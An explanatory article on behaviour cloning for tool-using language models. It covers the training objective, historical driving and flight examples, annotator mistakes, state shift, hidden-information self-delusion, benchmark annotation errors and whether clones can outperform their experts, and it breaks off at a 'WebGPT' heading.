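# Behaviour cloning from human demonstrations: the near-optimal-expert assumption and compounding errors in models that use tools

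## What is behaviour cloning, and how does it teach a model to use tools?

Behaviour cloning trains a model to act by copying recorded behaviour. A skilled person performs a task while a computer logs what they see and do at each moment. A training program then adjusts the model to predict the person's actions from what they saw, and the trained model does the task alone. Engineers have used the method since about 1990 to steer vehicles, fly simulated aircraft and control robots. It is now also a common early stage in teaching language models, the text-predicting networks behind chatbots, to use tools for tasks such as searching the web, querying a database, editing code or issuing a refund.

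Behaviour cloning does not require its users to define success. Reinforcement learning, the main alternative, lets a model try actions and strengthens those that earn reward. Someone must first write a formula that scores the results, and the model must then make many attempts, some of them costly or unsafe. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) point out in the robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that an expert can sometimes demonstrate a task more easily or safely than an engineer can program it or write a formula to score it.

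### Terms and training objective

The vocabulary comes from robotics and control and applies to language models with little change. A *policy* is a rule that gives a probability for each action in each state. Here it is usually a trained model, written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, where $\theta$ is the model's adjustable numbers. The *state* $s$ is everything the policy is given when it chooses, and the *action* $a$ is what it chooses. A *trajectory* is an alternating sequence of states and actions, $s_1, a_1, s_2, a_2, \ldots, s_T, a_T$, and the number of actions $T$ is the *horizon* of the task. A *rollout* is one complete run of a policy in its environment, as opposed to a test on recorded states. The *expert* is the person or model whose actions the training copies, whether or not those actions are good. A *demonstration* is a trajectory recorded from the expert, and the *clone* is the policy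 that training produces.

Given $N$ demonstrations, training looks for the $\theta$ that minimises

$$\hat{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\log \pi_\theta\!\left(a^i_t \mid s^i_t\right).$$

The quantity inside the sum is the *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded action. It is zero when the model was certain of that action, 0.69 when the probability was one half, and 4.6 when it was one in a hundred. Other losses can work, such as squared error for a steering angle, but log loss is standard for text.

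What does a model learn by minimising this? With enough demonstrations, the average loss per action approaches an expectation that splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_E}\Big[\,H\big(\pi_E(\cdot\mid s)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_E(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy and $d_E$ is the distribution of states that the expert visits. The entropy $H$ measures how much the expert's actions vary in the same state, and training cannot change it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the clone's probabilities are from the expert's, and it is zero only when the two agree. The loss is therefore lowest when the clone chooses each action as often as the expert does in the same state. If the expert errs one time in twenty in some state, the ideal clone does too. The formula does not account for whether the task succeeded or for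 states outside $d_E$.

### Origins in driving and flying

The best-known ancestor of behaviour cloning is ALVINN, a small neural network that drove a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. In *ALVINN*, the 1988 paper that introduced the network, Pomerleau trained it on 1,200 computer-generated road images, each paired with the correct curve to steer, rather than on a human's driving. After training, the van followed a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second. Pomerleau already planned to train on a person's driving, and foresaw that the network would need examples of returning to the road centre after a mistake as well as examples of accurate driving.

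In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau then had a person drive the van. The network took the current camera image as its state and the driver's steering direction as the action to predict. A good driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recordings contained no view of the road from its edge and no steering that would bring the van back. Pomerleau used software to shift each image left and right in quarter-metre steps, seven each way, which made 14 extra images in which the van appeared off centre. The software also changed the steering direction to match. The network learned a road in about five minutes and could then drive at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. This worked because the steering correction can be calculated from how far the van has strayed, but there is no such formula for a conversation with a customer.

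Pomerleau also had to guard against the driver's mistakes. The program trained on 200 scenes at a time and regularly replaced 15 of them with new ones. It discarded the ten scenes that the network already predicted best and five others at random. The random five were needed because always keeping the hardest scenes would have gradually filled the training set with moments when the driver had steered wrongly.

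The name comes from a separate line of research. Sammut (1996), in *Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning*, credits the first demonstration of "behavioural cloning" to Michie, Bain and Hayes-Michie, who applied it to balancing a pole in 1990. The "clones" were the agents that a program derived from examples of human skill. Bain and Sammut (2001), in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, describe the best-known case. Three people each flew the same plan 30 times in a flight simulator, which produced about 90,000 logged events. Because they flew the plan in different ways, the researchers used a decision-tree program to turn each pilot's log into a separate autopilot made of if-then rules. A pilot takes a second or more to react, so the researchers paired each action with an earlier state, which would contain what the pilot was responding to. The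 rules flew smoothly under familiar conditions, but Bain and Sammut warn that in a situation outside the recorded experience, "the clone can fail entirely".

### From steering to tool calls

Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describes how a language model generates text in terms of states and actions. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), which is added to the text to form the next state. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains a language model further on example responses, so that it learns to predict each token in them. Sun shows that this minimises the log loss on the expert's tokens in the expert's contexts, which is the formula above. Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations is therefore behaviour cloning, and some recent papers use this older name. For example, *Agentic Proposing* (2026) uses "behavioral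 cloning" to describe fine-tuning on a teacher model's reflections and tool calls.

A tool call is also text, typically the name of a function and its arguments, but a separate program executes it and adds the result to the transcript. The next state then depends on something the model did not write. *Davinci-Tool* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) formalises a trajectory accordingly. The policy sees the user's request, the available tools and the history of earlier calls and results. It chooses a call and receives an observation, and after the last call it writes a final response. The state is thus the whole transcript so far.

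It is convenient to treat a complete call as one action, even though the model writes it token by token. The two views agree. If a call $a$ consists of the tokens $w_1, \ldots, w_K$, then

$$\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\log \pi_\theta(w_k \mid s, w_1, \ldots, w_{k-1}),$$

so the loss on the call is the sum of the losses on its tokens. *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (2025) gives the cloning loss at this level, with each action conditioned on the task instruction and the full history. Some systems choose from a much smaller menu. In *Training the Orchestrator* (2026), the policy only picks which of 21 specialised agents should act next.

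Suppose a shop uses a language model to answer customers and gives it three tools: `look_up_order`, `issue_refund` and `send_email`. The shop allows refunds within 30 days of delivery. A customer writes that the mug in order 4417 arrived broken. An *annotator*, a human expert hired to record demonstrations, resolves the request in three actions, so the horizon is 3. The probabilities below are invented examples of what a partly trained model might assign to the annotator's actions.

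| Step | State (what the policy sees) | Expert's action | Model's probability | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shop rules, tool descriptions, the customer's message | `look_up_order(4417)` | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 2 | All of that, plus the first call and its result: one mug, €18, delivered six days ago | `issue_refund(4417, 18.00)` | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 3 | All of that, plus the second call and its result: refund accepted | `send_email(...)`, with a 40-token message confirming the refund | 0.13 | 2.05 |

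The total loss is 2.67, and training lowers it by raising the three probabilities. Their product is 0.07, the chance that the model would reproduce the annotator's actions exactly, given the same tool results. In *Tool Learning with Foundation Models*, a survey of the field, Qin, Hu and colleagues (2023) state the cloning objective as maximising a product of this kind. For a single demonstration, maximising the product has the same solution as minimising the total loss, because the total loss is minus the logarithm of the product.

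More than three quarters of the loss in the table comes from the email because it is long, even though the model gives each of the email's tokens a probability of about 0.95. Log loss adds up over tokens, regardless of the consequences of an error. A refund of €180 instead of €18 may differ by only a token or two, while a harmless change in the wording of an email can add far more to the loss.

The tool results appear in the states, but the loss is not computed on them. In *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026), which describes a research agent, no tool runs during this stage of training. The context contains the recorded results, and the objective covers only the expert's thoughts and calls. Yuan and colleagues also exclude tool outputs from the loss. However, according to *Training the Orchestrator*, earlier projects such as AgentTuning and FireAct typically computed the loss over the entire text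 of a trajectory.

Because the tool results are recorded, the model's own choices don't affect the transcript during training. Suppose the model would have refunded €180 at step 2. The loss pushes it towards €18, and step 3 begins from a transcript in which the correct refund has already gone through, so the training data doesn't show what a €180 refund would have led to.

### Where demonstrations come from

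Qin and colleagues sort demonstrations by how much human work they require. The most laborious method is to have people record every action, as they did for WebGPT, a model that learned to operate a search engine, and for agents in WebShop, a simulated online store. It takes less work to start from recordings that show what happened but lack the actions. Baker and colleagues labelled the actions in a small amount of Minecraft play, trained a model to infer the actions in the rest, and used the inferred actions as demonstrations. Toolformer required even less human work. The model generated its own examples of tool use from a handful that people had written, and a filter removed the poor ones. Qin and colleagues warn that when the labelled starting set is small, training may amplify its biases.

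Producing training data with human experts remains a large business. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), the start-up Mercor, which sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than 4 million US dollars a day, or roughly 130 dollars each. That total covers training data in general, so it is only an upper limit on what Mercor spends on demonstrations. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the people who do such work as corporate professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, full-time employees with a sideline, and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

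Another possible source is ordinary work at a computer. In April 2026 Meta announced a tool, the Model Capability Initiative, that would log its employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks. The company argued that if it was building agents to do everyday tasks on computers, "our models need real examples of how people actually use them" (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). More than 1,500 workers signed a petition against the scheme, and Meta let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption. On 22 June, *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (Washenko, 2026) reported that Meta was halting the programme after it had exposed sensitive data to the whole company. In September, *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (Business Standard, 2026) still described it as suspended. Accounts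 conflict on whether Meta ever trained a model on the recordings (Token Runner, 2026, *Teaching AI to Do Your Job*), so the episode is stronger evidence that developers want such data than that they have used it.

In published research on tool use, the expert is now usually another model. *Training the Orchestrator* describes the dominant pattern as "a strong teacher acts, the student imitates". Yuan and colleagues' pipelines produced 30,395 demonstrations, averaging about six tool calls each, and kept a demonstration only if a program could verify that it had achieved the requested outcome. Fine-tuning a 30-billion-parameter model on this collection raised its score from 52.4 to 85.1 on τ²-bench, which tests agents in customer-service settings, and from 16.9 to 52.8 on MCP-Atlas, another test of tool use. A further stage of training, on comparisons between better and worse actions, added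 only about three points to each score. These results suggest that cloning alone can teach a model a great deal about using tools, at least when the demonstrations have been checked first.

MiroThinker reports that raw trajectories from strong language models frequently contained repeated text, misspelt tool names, unparseable arguments, calls to tools that did not exist, and failures to retry after an error. A model trained on unchecked trajectories learns these habits along with the useful ones.

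### The two assumptions

Behaviour cloning rests on what Qin and colleagues call "the general assumption that the expert's behavior is optimal or near-optimal". Sun makes the stricter assumption that every recorded decision is optimal, while Gammelli and colleagues require behaviour that is optimal or at least good. Cloning needs some version of this assumption because the loss doesn't measure success. If the annotator had skipped the order lookup and refunded whatever sum the customer named, training would have raised the probability of that action just as readily.

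The other assumption is that the clone, once it acts alone, will meet states like those the expert met. Low loss on the expert's states does not guarantee that the clone will act well in others. *Policy-induced shift*, which many papers call covariate shift, is the difference between the states the expert visited and those the clone reaches through its own actions. In the shop, the clone might request a refund with a wrong order number and receive an error message, which no demonstration contains. Over a long task, one such mistake can lead to others. *Environment shift* is a difference caused by changes in the world, such as when the shop renames a tool or begins to require a reason code for each refund.

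A better expert does not make the assumption about states more likely to hold, and can make it less likely. ALVINN's driver kept to the centre of the road, as a good driver should, so the recordings contained no examples of how to return to it.

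## What does it mean to assume a near-optimal expert, and what happens when annotators make mistakes?

A clone can perform poorly because it copied its expert badly, or because it copied a poor expert well. To separate the two causes, let $J(\pi)$ be the reward that a policy $\pi$ earns on average over a whole task. The reward is whatever the user wants more of. In the shop, it could be 1 when the policy resolves a customer's request correctly and 0 when it doesn't. Then

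$$J(\text{best}) - J(\text{clone}) = \underbrace{\big[J(\text{best}) - J(\text{expert})\big]}_{\text{expert gap}} + \underbrace{\big[J(\text{expert}) - J(\text{clone})\big]}_{\text{imitation gap}}.$$

Suppose the best possible policy would resolve 98% of requests, the annotators resolve 90%, and the clone resolves 85%. The clone falls 13 points short of the best policy, with 8 points due to the expert gap and 5 to the imitation gap.

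Standard guarantees for behaviour cloning limit only the imitation gap, $J(\text{expert}) - J(\text{clone})$. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove bounds on this gap in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* and stress that the expert can be any policy, good or bad. If the expert always acts the same way in the same state, and the model is flexible enough to represent the expert's policy, doubling the number of demonstrations halves their bound. The shop could therefore bring its clone close to 90% by recording many more conversations, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the clone would reach 98%.

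Assuming a near-optimal expert means assuming that the expert gap is small. A guarantee about copying the expert is a guarantee about doing the task well only if this assumption holds. The assumption always refers to a particular task and reward. An annotator who is close to optimal at satisfying customers might be far from optimal at controlling the shop's costs.

Developers sometimes rely on the general competence of their annotators. *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (2025) describes 312 recordings of people working on their own Windows computers. The annotators could discard a recording they disliked or rewrite the task description to match what they had actually done, and automatic rules removed some faulty steps. The paper gives these measures and "humans' proficiency in computer use" as the reason for not checking the recordings further. Rewriting the description can turn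 a failed attempt at one task into a correct demonstration of another with little effort, but only if the annotator notices the failure.

### Random slips

*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), a review of failed runs by web-browsing agents, defines mistakes in a way that also suits human recordings. Its reviewers look for the first thing the agent did, omitted or wrongly believed that made success within its remaining actions materially less likely, and they do not count harmless exploration. By this standard, an annotator who refunds €180 instead of €18 has made a mistake, but one who opens the wrong menu and closes it again has not.

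A random slip is an error that an annotator would avoid on most attempts. Log loss is lowest when the clone's probabilities match the expert's, so the clone learns to make slips as often as the expert does. If the expert slips on two of 100 visits to the same state, the clone learns to slip there with probability 0.02. It can't give those slips zero probability, because its loss would then be infinite. A language model rarely sees the same transcript twice, so in practice it learns roughly how often slips occur in similar situations.

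Small error rates add up over a long task. If annotators have an independent 2% chance of making a mistake at each step, the chance that a 30-step demonstration contains no mistakes is $0.98^{30}\approx 0.55$, so about 45% of demonstrations contain at least one. The figure is 6% for a three-step refund and 87% for a 100-step task. A clone that matched these probabilities exactly and sampled its actions from them would also make at least one mistake in about 45% of its 30-step tasks. Keeping only flawless demonstrations would discard almost half of the 30-step data.

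Discarding every demonstration that contains a mistake might remove some of the most useful examples. When an annotator makes a mistake and then fixes it, the recording shows how to recover. In *OpenCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that insisting on all-correct recordings limits a model's ability to detect errors and recover from them, so they allowed mistakes in the 22,625 demonstrations they collected of people using desktop computers, averaging 18.6 steps each. A language model compared the screenshots before and after each step, and training skipped the steps it judged wrong or redundant.

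### Shared habits and different strategies

A habit that all the annotators share is harder to find than one annotator's slip, because no recording contradicts it. Suppose the shop's instructions omit that customers may ask for a replacement, so every annotator issues a refund. The recorded frequency of refunds is 100%, so the clone's probability of refunding approaches 1, and hiring more annotators with the same instructions pushes it closer. Checks based on agreement will also miss the mistake. *GUI-Libra* (2026), which trains agents to operate apps and websites, discards recorded steps that a model seldom reproduces when predicting them again. This can remove odd or inaccurate actions, but it will tend to keep a universal habit, because the model can easily predict it.

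Annotators can also differ without anyone being wrong. One might find an order by its number and another by the customer's email address. If both methods work equally well, the expert gap is zero, and log loss teaches the clone to use each method as often as the annotators did. A model that outputs a single number and is trained with squared error learns the average instead. If half the drivers pass a tree on the left and half on the right, it steers into the tree. Language models avoid this averaging because they give each possible call its own probability.

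Cloned models can still go wrong by mixing strategies partway through a task. For example, some annotators might email a customer before issuing a refund, while others do the reverse. A model that saw only the customer's latest message could send two emails and no refund. The full transcript shows which of these actions the model has already taken, so it has the information it needs to complete the remaining one.

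### Faults introduced by recording

Recording software can spoil a demonstration even when the annotator makes no mistakes. Wang and colleagues' recorder captured thousands of small mouse and keyboard events in a typical task, which a program then merged into a shorter list of clicks, scrolls and typed text. Each action needed a screenshot to serve as its state. In a screenshot taken just before a click, the cursor is often already on the button. A model trained on such images can predict the click from the cursor's position without learning which button the task requires, and that cue is missing when the model acts alone. Wang and colleagues therefore searched backwards for a frame from before the mouse began to move.

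*UI-Mate* (2026), a report on Tencent's computer-use agent, lists further faults. A button may change colour when the cursor hovers over it, which also reveals the answer, and a screenshot may catch a window that has only half loaded. The recording tool can also contaminate the data. For example, if an annotator clicks a "pause recording" button, the clone learns to look for a button that its users don't have. Tencent's team replaced misleading screenshots with earlier or later frames where it could, and removed recordings contaminated by the tool.

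### Actions based on hidden information

An annotator may know something the clone cannot see. Suppose a warehouse colleague phones to say a parcel is lost, and the annotator refunds the customer without looking anything up. The recording contains the refund but not the phone call. A clone trained on many such recordings learns to refund a certain share of customers without checking, but it can't learn which customers to refund.

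A subtler problem arises after the clone acts. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains it with a game. One of two boxes holds a prize, worth $+1$, and the other holds a frog, worth $-1$. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The recordings show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. A model trained on them correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and that the box the expert opens always contains the prize.

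When the model chooses for itself, it correctly picks a box at random, but then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, when the true chance is one half. The expert's choice of box 1 was good evidence of where the prize was, because the expert knew. The model treats its own choice as the same kind of evidence, even though a random choice gives no information about the prize. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

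The mathematics shows exactly where the error enters. Let $\theta$ be the hidden fact, $a$ the action and $o$ the observation that follows. After watching an expert, the correct belief about $\theta$ is

$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a).$$

The middle factor is the evidence contained in the expert's choice. If the model chose $a$ without knowing $\theta$, that factor must go:

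$$P(\theta\mid \mathrm{do}(a),o)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a).$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$, from causal inference, marks an action imposed from outside rather than one that arose from the hidden fact. The model may treat the consequences of its action as evidence about that fact, but not the action itself.

Ortega and colleagues also tried a task with repeated choices, a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An imperfect expert who knew the best arm pulled it 60% of the time and each other arm 10% of the time. A model of this expert then played for 20 rounds without being told which arm was best. It settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs in which it treated its own past pulls as evidence. In one of those two, it pulled the same wrong arm 19 times and won five of the 20 rounds. It found the best arm in all three runs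 that used the corrected formula.

The model kept pulling an arm after losing because each pull raised its confidence in that arm more than a loss lowered it. Pulling an arm multiplies the odds that it is the best, compared with any other arm, by $0.6/0.1=6$. A loss should then divide those odds by 3, so pulling an arm and losing doubles them. The corrected formula removes the factor of 6, so a loss cuts the odds to a third.

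A language model in the shop could go wrong in the same way. Suppose it issues a refund without checking the order. The transcript now resembles those in which the annotator knew the parcel was lost, so a likely next action is an email telling the customer that the shop has confirmed the loss. Ortega and colleagues note that the effect is small when the observations reveal the hidden fact, as they would if a tool returned the parcel's status. They use toy problems and an imagined conversation with a fast-food chatbot, which show how the error arises but not how often it affects real systems.

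More recordings would not solve the problem, even if they covered every possible sequence of events. When the model's choice differs from the recorded one, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Switching to another recording that begins with the model's action doesn't help either, because the hidden fact may have been different when that recording was made. Training needs either assumptions about what the expert knew or an informed expert who can say what to do after the model's own actions.

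Hidden information also complicates the division into two gaps. The informed expert in the box game earns 1 on average, while any policy that can't see where the prize is earns 0. If "best" means the best policy available to the clone, the expert gap is $-1$ and the imitation gap is at least 1. Bounds like those of Foster and colleagues don't apply here, because they assume the expert based its choices on the same state the clone sees.

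Developers can accidentally introduce hidden information when they process recordings. Human recordings contain actions but no written reasoning, so *OpenCUA* and *UI-Mate* have a teacher model write the reasoning afterwards. Wang and colleagues show the teacher a red marker where the person clicked. Reasoning that relies on such a clue would teach the clone to state conclusions that its own screen doesn't support. *UI-Mate* therefore includes checks that reject reasoning with this kind of leak.

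### How much does the expert's skill matter?

The clearest experiment comes from robotics. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021), six people remotely controlled simulated robot arms. Two were experienced, two were adequate and two were inexperienced, and each recorded 50 demonstrations per task. One task was to move a drinks can into a bin, and a harder one was to fit a square nut onto a rod. The researchers then used different groups' recordings to train a plain clone, which saw only the current situation, and a clone with memory of recent moments. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

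| Operators | Demonstrations | Can: plain clone | Can: with memory | Nut: plain clone | Nut: with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 100 | 56.7 | 92.0 | 22.0 | 39.3 |
| Adequate | 100 | 72.0 | 95.3 | 27.3 | 45.3 |
| Experienced | 100 | 83.3 | 99.3 | 58.7 | 66.0 |
| Inexperienced and experienced | 200 | 76.0 | 100.0 | 46.7 | 73.3 |

With the same number of demonstrations, the plain clone succeeded with the nut more than twice as often when it copied experienced operators. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (2026), which still uses these recordings as a test, reports that all the recorded attempts succeeded. If success is the only measure, the expert gap is therefore zero for every group, and the whole difference comes from the imitation gap. The less skilled operators took longer to finish, and Mandlekar and colleagues mention noisy movements and missed grasps as typical signs of lower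 proficiency. Clumsy demonstrations are evidently harder to copy even when they succeed, and a check that looks only at the final outcome would accept them all.

Adding the inexperienced operators' recordings to those of the experienced ones made the plain clone worse at both tasks but made the clone with memory better. One possible reason is that the remembered movements indicate which style of operator the clone is following, so it can stay consistent. Language models also receive their history as input, so they might benefit from mixed data too, though results from robot arms may not carry over to tool calls. Data quality still mattered for the clone with memory. It succeeded at the nut task 84% of the time when trained on 200 demonstrations by a single experienced operator, compared with 73.3% when trained on the mixed set of the same size.

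The experiments also give evidence about demonstrators who use different strategies. When Mandlekar and colleagues replaced a policy that could represent several distinct movements with one that always produced a single movement, performance on the six operators' data fell sharply, by 58% on one two-armed task.

In another test, one operator recorded two demonstrations from each of 100 starting positions, one that put the can in the bin and one that deliberately threw it outside. A clone that reproduced this mixture exactly would succeed half the time. The plain clone reached 64% and the clone with memory 70%, though these figures somewhat overstate typical performance because they are the best result from each training run. By comparison, both clones reached 95% or more when trained on 200 successful demonstrations by one experienced operator.

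### Mistakes in datasets of tool use

An annotator's mistake in a training set changes the model. If the annotator records a refund of €180 instead of the correct €18, training makes the model more likely to refund €180. The same mistake in a benchmark's reference answer changes only the score, because a model that correctly refunds €18 is marked wrong. The error rates below come from benchmarks. They give an idea of how often datasets of this kind contain mistakes, but they don't measure how much faulty demonstrations harm a cloned model.

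AndroidControl is a benchmark of actions that people performed on Android phones. In *AndroidControl-Curated*, Leung, Xi and Zuo (2025) judged about 30% of it to be flawed. To find the flaws, they took the tasks that three strong agents had all failed, asked a language model to diagnose each one and propose a correction, and had human experts review a large random sample of the corrections. Some instructions were unclear, some reference answers were wrong, and some tasks accepted only one of several actions that would have worked. On the revised benchmark, the best model's score rose from about 60% to 76.5%. Part of the rise is unrelated to annotators' mistakes, because the revised scoring also accepts a click anywhere on the right button instead of requiring the recorded coordinates.

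The same flaws may well affect training. Leung and colleagues began their audit after noticing that training on larger and apparently better sets of AndroidControl data sometimes made a model less accurate. *GUI-Libra* draws most of its training data from AndroidControl and similar phone datasets, and describes such recordings as "inevitably noisy", with wrong action types and inaccurate coordinates.

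*WebChoreArena* (2025) examined WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on replicas of shops, forums and other websites. Of the 684 tasks considered, three agents had all failed 229. About 134 of these were faulty, 75 because of annotation errors, including ambiguous instructions, and 59 because of scoring problems. Annotation errors therefore affected at least 11% of the 684 tasks. This is a minimum because the review left out any task that at least one agent had passed.

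Scoring programs cause many false failures by themselves. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reviewed failure verdicts from five benchmarks and found 15.3% of them wrong. In 10.7% of cases the program rejected acceptable behaviour, and in 4.7% the task was broken. WebArena, for example, failed an agent that had correctly listed the five book recommendations it was asked for. Audits that count every false failure as an annotator's mistake would therefore overstate how often annotators err.

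Function-calling datasets contain similar faults. *Switchcraft* (2026), which concerns choosing between models for tool calls, uses ConFETTI, a set of 506 conversational examples. After finding reference answers with the wrong function or arguments in early experiments, the researchers had GPT-5 check every example against the conversation and the available functions. A person then accepted, rejected or edited each suggested correction. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) applies a similar procedure to database queries, in which a program flags suspected errors and SQL experts make the final decision.

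Checking every test example can reveal wrong reference answers that checking only the models' failures would miss. An audit of failures finds a wrong answer only when the models disagree with it, so it misses cases where they repeat the annotators' mistake. Cloned models would be expected to repeat it if the same people, or people with the same instructions, produced both the training data and the test. A clone that had learned to refund every customer would then get full marks, while a better policy that offered replacements would lose marks. Such a test measures agreement with the expert instead of $J$, so it cannot detect the expert gap. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of tool-calling tests, proposes scoring separately whether the model called the right tool, whether it completed the task and whether the outcome was correct. A test that checks the outcome directly can credit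 a policy that succeeds in a way no annotator recorded.

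## Can a clone do better than the people it copied?

A perfect clone performs exactly as well as its expert and reproduces the expert's mistakes. This eliminates the imitation gap between clone and expert, but the expert gap, which is how far the expert falls short of optimal performance, stays the same.

When several people record demonstrations, a perfect clone earns their average. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove this for single decisions. Suppose $k$ experts with policies $\pi_1,\ldots,\pi_k$ each label an equal share of the same states. Log loss is lowest when the clone's probabilities are the average of theirs. Expected reward is a weighted sum of those probabilities, so

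$$J(\text{clone})=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}J(\pi_i)\;\le\;\max_i J(\pi_i).$$

The clone can beat the weaker experts but not the best one. In practice, clones also tend to score near the average. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, cloned a partly trained program on seven Atari video games, using ten demonstrations per game. In Enduro the demonstrations averaged 85.5 points and the clone 83.4. In Seaquest the figures were 524 and 530. According to the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), an imitator is not generally meant to outperform its expert.

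The proof assumes the clone samples its actions with the probabilities it learned, and that all the experts meet the same mix of states. If either assumption fails, a clone can sometimes beat every expert it copied.

### Taking the most probable action

Developers can change how a trained model picks its actions without retraining it. The usual control is the *temperature* $\tau$, which reshapes the learned probabilities:

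$$\pi_\tau(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi(a\mid s)^{1/\tau}.$$

At temperature $\tau=1$, the model samples actions from the distribution it learned. A lower temperature shifts probability towards actions that were already likely, and near zero the model almost always takes the most probable one.

Suppose that in every state 70% of annotators take the right action and the other 30% split evenly among three different mistakes, and that a mistake at one step doesn't make a mistake at the next more likely. The table gives the chance that a perfect clone acts correctly, and compares it with the chance when 70% of annotators make the same mistake.

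| Case | $\tau=1$ | $\tau=0.5$ | $\tau$ near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered mistakes, one step | 70% | 94% | 100% |
| Scattered mistakes, ten steps in a row | 3% | 55% | 100% |
| 70% make the same mistake, one step | 30% | 16% | 0% |

When the annotators' mistakes are scattered across different actions, always choosing the most probable action works like taking a vote among them. The clone then makes no mistakes, even though each annotator would complete ten steps without a mistake only 3% of the time. The right action doesn't need a majority, as long as it is more common than any single mistake.

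Always taking the most probable action makes a clone worse when most of the demonstrators share a mistake. Suppose 70% of annotators refund customers who should have been offered a replacement, and the rest offer the replacement. A clone that samples would still act correctly 30% of the time, but one that takes the most probable action never would, so it would fail every task that involves this decision. Lowering the temperature in this case makes the clone's errors more frequent.

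The majority can also be split between different ways of doing the same thing. Suppose 60% of annotators look up the order before refunding, divided equally between searching by order number, email address and name, while the other 40% refund without looking. Each kind of lookup then has a probability of 20%, so the most probable complete call is the careless refund. A language model that picks the most probable token at each point might still avoid this, because all three lookups begin with `look_up_order`, which gives that opening a combined probability of 60%.

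### Evidence from chess and from simulated experts

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on about a billion human games from Lichess, a free chess website. They trained three networks of 50 million parameters, one on games by players rated up to 1000, one up to 1300 and one up to 1500. The networks were given only the moves as text, without the board or the rules. Each then played Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three levels of difficulty, and forfeited the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

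At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. They outperformed those players only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform those players at any temperature.

To see where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each possible move in 100 games played by the weakest network. Lowering the temperature raised the average chance only from 37.8% to 40.0%, but in a few positions the chance rose by more than five percentage points. This fits the idea that lowering the temperature works like a vote that removes occasional blunders. A player rated 1000 may play much like a player rated 1500 who occasionally blunders at random.

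Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third network failed because stronger players' mistakes are less varied, so a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player with random blunders. They measured how much players' moves varied in common positions and found that the variety fell as the rating limit rose. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on three networks, and the measurement leaves out most of the middle game, where nearly every position is unique.

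Those unique positions matter for tool use as well, because a long transcript, like a chess game, soon reaches a state that nobody has recorded. The proofs assume that the clone is tested in states its experts labelled. The chess networks improved even without this, so the vote can evidently work across similar states as well as identical ones. It doesn't supply moves that none of the players would have found, and Zhang and colleagues say that their results are no evidence of new abstract reasoning.

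Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, controlled the experts' mistakes more closely by simulating the experts. Each one knew some facts about a fictional world of people, places and occupations, and held random false beliefs about the rest. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on paragraphs by these experts. With 100 experts who were each right about 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it chose its most probable answer. When it sampled answers at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts'. Only about 20 experts were right on a typical question, but the other 80 rarely agreed on a wrong answer, so the right answer was usually the most common.

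Abreu and colleagues also studied experts who specialise, which breaks the assumption that everyone meets the same states. Suppose one annotator in the shop resolves 95% of refund requests and 60% of technical ones, and a colleague does the reverse. If each records only their own speciality, an exact copy of the recordings resolves 95% of both kinds. Neither annotator would manage more than 77.5% on an even mix. The clone needs no low temperature for this, but it does need people to record more of what they are good at. For two experts $a$ and $b$, the condition is

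$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[(r_a(s)-r_b(s))\,(g_a(s)-g_b(s))\big]>0,$$

where $r_a(s)$ is the reward expert $a$ earns on average in state $s$, and $g_a(s)$ is the share of the recordings of that state that come from $a$. The clone outperforms each person across the whole job, though it is no better than the specialist in either half of it. A shop that sent each request to the right specialist would do just as well.

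### WebGPT

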